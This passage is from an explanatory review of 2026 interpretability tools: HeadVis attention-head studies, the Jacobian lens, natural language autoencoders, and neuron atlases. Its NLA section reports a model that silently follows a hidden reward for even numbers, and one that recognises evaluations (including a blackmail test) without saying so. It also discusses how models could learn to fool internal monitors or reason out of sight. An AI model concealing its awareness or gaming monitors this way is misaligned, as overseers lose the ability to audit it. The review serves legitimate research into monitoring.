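Kamath and colleagues also tested some of their attributions by intervening. For a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and named other typical aunts. They had to change 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they held the attention of the other heads fixed. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their attention is free to change, which could make an intervention on a single head look ineffective.

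The attributions explain a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens. For example, if a head can attend to only two tokens, a token with a score of 3 gets 88% of the attention when the other scores 1, but only 50% when the other also scores 3. A head could use this to attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss such a rule because they studied one pair of tokens at a time.

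### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues began with induction heads, which researchers already understood fairly well. The scatter plot showed induction heads at all depths of the model. Those in early layers often match exact repetitions, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation, its antonym, or a related family term, such as "aunt" with "uncle". Others match the first item of one list with the first item of another.

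One middle-layer head seemed to match "gleam" with "dream" by sound, though it initially looked like an ordinary induction head. In a passage of verse, the "'m" in "I'm" attended to the token after an earlier "I'm". But the strongest attention came from "gleam", which hadn't appeared before, so exact repetition couldn't explain it. Hovering over "gleam" showed that it attended to the line break after "dream".

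The QK attributions supported this. The main feature at "gleam" represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and it interacted with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV attributions looked like ordinary induction, since a feature for the line break led to a feature that promotes a line break. The head therefore needs only a loose match to make an exact copy. It seems to help the model end a line after a rhyme, which doesn't require planning the rhyme.

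Here the views worked well together, but the induction score is a poor guide to heads like this one because it counts only exact repetitions. A head that matched only rhymes could have a low score, and someone who looked only at the highest scores would miss it. The explanation would be more convincing with a test on new text, such as replacing "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme and checking whether the attention disappears.

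### A head with three jobs

The next head had already featured in Anthropic's research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to calculate the width of the line in characters. Its dataset examples showed that it also does two other things:

- The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
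- It splits long words such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.

PCA plots suggested that the three jobs are distinct, rather than one job applied to different tokens with similar queries and keys, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three jobs. The researchers had coloured the points using simple rules about the tokens, so the labels didn't depend on the plots. Few of the examples they read fell outside the three jobs. These results are good evidence that the head is polysemantic. A stronger test, which Luger and colleagues suggest as future work, would be to build three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original head's output.

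The exact scope of each job was harder to determine. The tokenizer splits all the years from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and the attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the particular three digits that followed. Both facts suggested that the head handled all of these years. But when the researchers changed only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly from 1000 to 1986 and not from 1987 on.

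They don't explain the cutoff, which hadn't been visible in the attention patterns or the attributions. Trying a few years by hand would probably have missed it too. Only 13 of the 1,000 years are exceptions, so ten years chosen at random would include at least one about 12% of the time.

A polysemantic head also differs from a polysemantic neuron because it can write in different directions. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need information from other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head can write (1, 0) for a year and (0, 1) for a line break, so later layers can distinguish the two from this head alone. A head can therefore have several jobs without superposition, but Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head does.

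### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered with "B". The original attribution graph traced the answer to the "B" in the list of options but didn't explain why the model chose that option. QK attributions showed that a "correct answer" feature at 1945 interacted with a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to A or C, and they report that the results confirmed the mechanism. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used the name "answer selection head" for any head with this mechanism, even if it also has others.

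When Luger and colleagues opened one of these heads in HeadVis, none of its top-activating passages contained a multiple-choice question. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, so the head presumably does something else most of the time. Its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what else it does, which the researchers say is typical of heads in the middle layers. The PCA plots showed no separate clusters, which could mean that the head has one function or that it has several the plots don't distinguish.

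The attributions were more useful. The QK circuit seemed to follow the same template for a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. It matched features for content the model had marked as relevant with features for being about to produce that content. The OV circuit always copied what was at the attended token. But each example involved entirely different features, so the head might have one general job or many specific ones.

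To find out, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that then pointed in a similar direction. Features can be at right angles and still become similar in this way. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but a key matrix that keeps only the first coordinate turns both into 1, so the head can't distinguish them. The features closest to "correct answer" after the multiplication were almost at right angles to it in the residual stream, and they represented other kinds of relevant content. The researchers found the same pattern on the query side. In the head with three jobs, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

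Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest of the dataset. Saying that the head attends to "relevant" tokens is certainly too loose, because almost any token it attends to could count as relevant after the fact, and it is hard to imagine an example that would refute the hypothesis.

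If the guess is right, it is also a problem for methods that split attention into simpler units, including the LORSA units in some attribution graphs. Each of these units writes in only one direction, so a head that can copy almost anything would become many units, and a user might not realise that they all do the same thing.

### Descriptions that a computer can run

Writing a description as code can make it precise. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write a Python program for each of 1,664 heads in four models, based on the head's strongest attention weights. Each program takes a text and predicts the head's attention weights. A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger. For example, if the real weights from one token are 0.8 and 0.2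 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

On new children's stories like those used to write the programs, the best program for each head averaged 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. The best program was usually one that Claude had written for another head, as it was for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2. This suggests that Claude often failed to identify what was distinctive about a head.

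Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads with their programs, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. But many of the best-fitting heads attend mainly to the first token and may contribute little. In TinyLlama, one of the models, replacing up to roughly a quarter of the heads was no better than switching them off.

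The programs take only the text as input, so the answer-selection head would be especially difficult for them. To predict where it attends in a multiple-choice question, a program would have to work out the correct answer. A precise description of this head probably needs to refer to features that earlier layers have computed.

### The item that does not belong

The last head is also in the middle layers. HeadVis's lists of top tokens contained many places and some people and teams, but the dataset examples were confusing. In one, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. In another, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

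The Kidd example suggested that the head might avoid obvious matches, so the researchers typed in sentences with one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

They then generated 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as being in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention had not depended on which country the cities were in, the foreign city would have received the most attention about 20% of the time.

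The head's queries and keys help explain this result. The researchers calculated a query for each country and a key for each city in simple phrases, then subtracted the average query and the average key. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices, countries and their own cities had a positive similarity of 0.17. The head therefore seems to suppress attention to the matching cities rather than directly increase attention to the foreign one. Softmax turns this suppression into attention to the foreign city. For example, if four matching cities each score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention among the five and each of the others about 9%.

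This is the most systematic test in the four investigations. When the researchers returned to the dataset, many examples still didn't fit clearly. Some weren't about places at all, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The controlled sentences isolated a real mechanism, but it is probably only part of what the head does.

QK attributions helped with the puzzling "Ivory" example. The strongest pair joined an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" to a Zambia feature at "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned. The researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

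| Name in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

Luger and colleagues emphasise that most other countries attended to "a" much more than Zambia did. This supports the hypothesis, but about three quarters of the drop from 0.87 to 0.08 also occurs with a typical country other than Zambia. Something specific to Ivory Coast, or to the word "Ivory", must therefore account for much of the original attention.

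The direction of attention is also reversed. In the test sentences, a country attends to the item that doesn't belong, but here the country that doesn't belong attends to a token associated with the rest of the passage. Luger and colleagues think both are cases of a broader behaviour. This is plausible, but that hypothesis is less precise than the one tested on the 185 sentences.

It was still unclear why "a" had a Zambia feature. HeadVis can rank heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens, so the researchers looked for one that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit earlier in the passage. They found an earlier head that did this and also wrote the same Zambia features at "a". Like the answer-selection head, it responds to information that earlier layers have placed at a token, so a view showing only which words attend to which can easily mislead.

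### The public version and Neuronpedia

Outsiders can't easily repeat the last investigation. The researchers needed a custom text box and a ranking of heads for a chosen pair of tokens, but Luger and colleagues say the open-source release includes neither. Anthropic published the interface but only outlines of the programs that prepare the data and run the live server, and it suggests having Claude complete them. The server outline includes an empty function for custom text but none for ranking heads. Computing attributions also requires a trained dictionary. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code. Anthropic's hosted demo covers some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads, with saved attributions for a few examples from the investigations.

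Neuronpedia has made the basic views much more widely available. It hosts pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. Their example is an induction head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small model with 192 heads. In a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", each token of the name attends to the token that followed its previous occurrence. Orange lines show where the selected token attends, and grey lines show which later tokens attend to it. Users can link to a head's page, embed it in another site or download its data.

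Lin and Chanin found this head with the Head Finder, which lists the heads that rank highest on a metric. Such a ranking matters more for large models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which has 5,120 heads. Neuronpedia offers four metrics: induction, attention to the previous token, attention to the same token, and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. None of them would single out a head for answer selection or for items that don't belong. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, a separate set of tools, compares heads by their overall attention patterns, so a user can start with one interesting head and look for similar ones.

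All of Neuronpedia's head data come from one collection of text, the Pile. This makes heads easier to compare across models than features, whose pages use different samples. But the data may miss behavior that heads show mainly in conversations, such as attending to a system prompt from much later in a chat, which Luger and colleagues would particularly like people to study.

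## The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders

In the HeadVis investigations, even the word "a" carried information about Zambia, which the researchers could see only because their dictionary had Zambia features. In 2026, Anthropic published two tools that describe an activation in words without such a dictionary. The Jacobian lens, released in July, gives a ranked list of words for any token at any layer, and natural language autoencoders, released in May, give a few short paragraphs. The user picks a token and reads the output without first finding the right feature.

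### How the lens works

The Jacobian lens corrects an older method, the logit lens, which multiplies the activation at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ as though the remaining layers did nothing. Neuronpedia uses the same shortcut to compute its lists of promoted tokens. The shortcut works reasonably well near the end of the model, but earlier layers represent concepts in different directions from the ones $W_U$ decodes, so the resulting words are often meaningless.

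Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore measured what the remaining layers do to an activation. They calculated how a small change to the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian, which the researchers averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

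$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{all prompts},\; s \ge t}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, and $s$ is position $t$ or any later one. The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by that matrix, normalises the result and applies the unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

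Suppose, with invented numbers and no normalisation, that an activation is (3, 1), and that $W_U$ reads "web" from the first coordinate and "spider" from the second. The logit lens scores "web" at 3 and "spider" at 1. But if

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

then the later layers turn (3, 1) into (0.6, 3.2) on average, and "spider" comes first.

The Jacobian lens averages over many prompts because the effect measured on a single prompt reflects how a concept is used there as well as the concept itself. In a question about legs, a push towards "spider" mainly raises the logit for "8". The same push raises the logits for other words in other contexts, and its most consistent effect over a thousand prompts should be on "spider" itself. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the words that a model is disposed to output at some point, not only the next one.

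### The animal that spins webs

Neuronpedia hosts a public page for the lens, with an example in which Qwen, an open model, is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Neuronpedia reports that Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and that the top word in the lens is "spiders", although the question never names the animal. Anthropic's own viewer has a table of the top word for every token at every layer, and users can pin a word to follow its rank through the model.

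Roughly the first third of the layers usually gives noise, at least in the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. The middle layers give concepts, and the last few give the next token. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 about 8% of the model's depth later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

So far the user knows only that "spider" is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the user can swap it for another concept. Each word has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. With the two words' directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the swap is

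$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amount of each word in the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap removes 2.5 units of the first and adds 2.5 of the second. Everything else stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues made such swaps in Claude at every token position, including these:

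| Prompt | Swap | Original output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Second line of a couplet, after "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Antonym of "small", in Chinese | big → long | 大 ("big") | 长 ("long") |

The first result is convincing because the answer is neither "spider" nor "ant", so a swap that only pushed the model towards saying "ant" would not produce a 6. The couplet is further evidence that Claude can plan a rhyme, since the change also affected the word before the rhyme. It doesn't show that the plan is represented at the line break, because the researchers intervened at every position.

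On Neuronpedia, the user also chooses the layers for a swap. The site's team found it easy to steer smaller models too hard, so they had to select fewer layers. A user should probably also try a second animal, such as a dog, and check that the answer becomes 4. By mid-2026, the site had ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

### Does the model use what the lens shows?

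Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider test on 50 questions, each with one hidden step, and chose the replacement at random from the same category. The expected new answer became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6". To check, the researchers compared the effects of swapping the hidden concept and swapping the answer. Swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

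They also tested whether the lens directions are special or any direction for a concept would work. They derived a vector for each concept without the lens and split it into a sum of a few lens directions (16 or 25) and a remainder. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. The other experiment used 90 questions with a hidden step, and the new answer had to rank first.

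| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Hidden-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The words' own lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part made of lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part made of lens directions had most of the effect, though it accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second. The first column is less surprising than it looks, since Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on output words. The second column is better evidence because the new answer was a different word from the swapped concept.

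The results were weaker when the researchers used one swap for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures were cases where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

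A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author in that language, and the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks.

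Conversely, the model could continue a passage with line breaks in about the right place, which requires tracking line length, even though no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. A user who sees no number in the lens therefore can't conclude that the model isn't tracking the length.

These results are the basis for the "global workspace" in the paper's title. The term comes from a neuroscience theory that people can report on and reason with only the small part of the brain's activity that many processes share. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions have a similar function in language models. They take no position on subjective experience, and they acknowledge that a transformer lacks much of the structure the theory describes, such as feedback loops. The swap results don't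 depend on the comparison with the brain.

### What the lens misses

The most obvious limit of the standard lens is that it has one direction per token, so a concept that needs several tokens has no entry of its own. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer words and phrases. They also suggest that the number words might have failed because the model's working representation of small numbers doesn't line up with the directions for the number tokens. Alternatively, the model might do such calculations outside the part that the lens can read. The swap results alone can't distinguish these explanations.

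The lens's coverage is also limited, since a combination of up to about 25 lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. This figure isn't comparable with the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet's feature dictionaries, because the lens wasn't trained to rebuild activations, but at least 90% of the variance is still outside the list of words. Gurnee and colleagues would say that most of this is automatic processing. They may be right, but someone looking for a specific behaviour can't assume the lens will show it.

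The matrix can also be wrong. The original lens averages over all positions equally, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and learns a weight for each, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the hidden steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present the work as preliminary, but it is a reason to rerun a surprising reading with J++ before relying on it.

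It is also unclear how much the Jacobian adds for everyday browsing. Gurnee and colleagues say that the much simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, particularly in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns a matrix for each layer by matching the model's final predictions. They consider it less useful than either, since it tends to skip the hidden step and show the answer. Researchers have since also applied the Jacobian lens to single neurons, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used its word lists to help choose neurons for safety tests.

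### Two models and a paragraph of text

A list of words leaves out how the words are related. If the lens shows "reward" and "even", the user can't tell whether the model predicts a reward for even numbers or for avoiding them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains models to write full descriptions of activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall shape as a sparse autoencoder, but its middle layer is English text instead of a list of feature activations.

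The first half, the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five snippets of text. It is not given the passage that the activation came from.

The second half, the activation reconstructor, is a copy of the same model cut off at the layer under study. It reads only the description and produces a vector. Training tries to make this vector match the original:

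$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(AV(h)) \rVert^2$$

Plain copies don't work because the verbalizer writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation, a kind of input it has never had. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated passages and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, the descriptions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

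The verbalizer and reconstructor were then trained together. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. Suppose a description that mentions a rabbit gives an error of 0.2 and one that mentions cooking gives 0.5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first, while the reconstructor learns from both to get closer to the true activation. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from where it started. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

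The reconstruction error does not reward a description for being true or even readable. In early experiments without Claude's summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The readable style therefore comes largely from the summaries, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these introduce unknown biases.

### What a user reads

Neuronpedia launched a page for NLAs of open models alongside the paper. It describes NLAs as a way to "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English", which is more than the evidence supports. In the viewers that accompany the paper, the user clicks a highlighted token in a transcript and reads the description of the activation at that token.

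In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model writes the second line, the description suggests a humorous verse about an animal and repeatedly mentions a rabbit. It also includes made-up quotations, such as a line in which somebody eats the carrot, and refers to a nonexistent request to fix a poem. The reader has to notice that the rabbit recurs and ignore the rest.

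### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the rabbit hypothesis by editing the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two resulting vectors as a steering direction, which they added only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

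This intervention on a Claude model at the line break is relevant to the dispute over rhyme planning. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, which is more precise than steering, had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where Anthropic had earlier located the plan.

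A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, without adding the word "odd". Steering with the difference made odd numbers more common, and worked better than steering with a random vector. The original behaviour is fragile, however, and the researchers say the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

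They also checked whether the two halves had developed a private code, in which case rewording the text should destroy the information. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

To see whether descriptions improve with training, the researchers built five tests with known answers, such as whether a description reveals a user's occupation when the text implies it. Scores generally rose as the reconstructions improved, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so most of that ability was present before the joint training began.

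Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 took a task to be a test but didn't say so. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them clearly referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it never mentioned the idea in its output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The researchers counted two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

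The measure also moved in the expected direction in further tests. Steering the model towards thinking it was in a test raised the count on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the count. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the count or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations.

This is good evidence that the descriptions pick up something related to evaluation awareness. The percentages mean little, because they depend on the number of tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently for each token, it would still count about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also be too low. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions indicated, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a statement didn't reflect it.

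### How invented detail can help

Descriptions from Opus 4.6's NLA often contain false claims about the original text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage doesn't mention. The errors are usually like this one, in a detail rather than the subject.

Such a detail could survive training because training scores a description only by its reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is (1, 0), where the first coordinate stands for Korean royal history and the second for a particular king. A vague description, "Asian history", might give the reconstruction (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.16. A description that falsely names the king might give (0.9, 0.1), with a lower error of 0.02.

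Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened it most, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to use the reconstructor to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so joint training doesn't seem to cause them, but it doesn't remove them either.

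The researchers suggest reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens. Both rules held up when they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims against the text. But nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and those are what a user most wants to know about. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might wrongly infer that the model under study was suspicious when the activation only encodes a suspicious request. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* is similarly cautious about descriptions that don't match the text. A description that says a baking recipe is about dogs is probably wrong about the computation, but the post doesn't call it false because the model might have represented dogs.

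### Outside attempts and other objections

Outside work partly supports the method. The researcher Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related pair of models. Andy Xu trained an NLA for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Neuronpedia's team found it "surprisingly workable" for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce more complex results such as the planned rhyme. Small NLAs may be unable to capture such results, or a model this small may not plan rhymes at all.

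*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* accepts that the method works well enough to release but argues that the descriptions are far from a complete reading of a model's thoughts. It also warns that if developers train a model by rewarding activations that produce harmless-looking descriptions, the model may learn to satisfy the reader, which would make the descriptions less useful for audits. This objection also applies to the lens and to any other tool for monitoring a model's internals.

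Activation oracles are models that answer a user's question about an activation. Starting from an NLA's verbalizer made better oracles than starting from an untrained copy, but a simpler approach, in which the model first learns to reproduce the text just before an activation, was often about as good and cost less. The oracles' scores changed by up to 10% with the wording of the question. An NLA's description has the advantage that the user hasn't suggested an answer.

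Computing requirements limit what an NLA can cover. For Gemma 3 27B, joint training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. Once fitted, the Jacobian lens needs only two matrix multiplications per reading.

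### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

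According to Lindsey, explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production and has used both the lens and NLAs in audits. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator can test a false reading and move on, as with the invented lines about the carrot, whereas nobody knows to check for something a monitor has missed.

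## The neuron atlases of 2026

The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders describe the residual stream as a whole. They can show that "spider" is present but not which part of the model put it there. A neuron's contribution is easier to trace because the neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so finding them doesn't require training a second network. But most neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons mostly scored poorly, and Bricken and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

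Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through neurons directly. An essay, two larger studies and several public collections of neurons followed in October and November.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

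*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is an essay by Cammarata, who led the work on curve detectors, started OpenAI's project on neuron descriptions, and now works at Goodfire. Its main claim, offered as a working hypothesis, is that most neurons are understandable and that researchers have misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

Part of that evidence was the car detector in InceptionV1. The next layer spreads the detector's information over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and took it as a sign that the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons. If so, later neurons should recover the car from that combination, but Cammarata now says that none do. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

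The other main argument concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where the original researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

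This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the mess in InceptionV1's last layer, since the number of neurons stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent than an image classifier.

Cammarata explains much of the apparent polysemanticity in language models as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its examples had nothing in common.

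Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In these figures, a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure applies to single poles, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have one job. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Cammarata also says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or two is partly a matter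 of taste.

### How agents described neurons

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic tests. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If this holds generally, a neuron page can focus on strong activations without missing much of what the neuron does, even though weak ones are far more common.

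They then traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used its output, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Two passages on different topics can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

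Research agents, which are language models that can run experiments on a neuron, wrote a description of each neuron studied. A judge model then used the descriptions in several tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token | Recovers 73% of the damage from ablation that could be recovered |
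| Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger activations than any in a 10-billion-token corpus |

The first result sounds better than it is, because random passages rarely expose a description that is much too broad.

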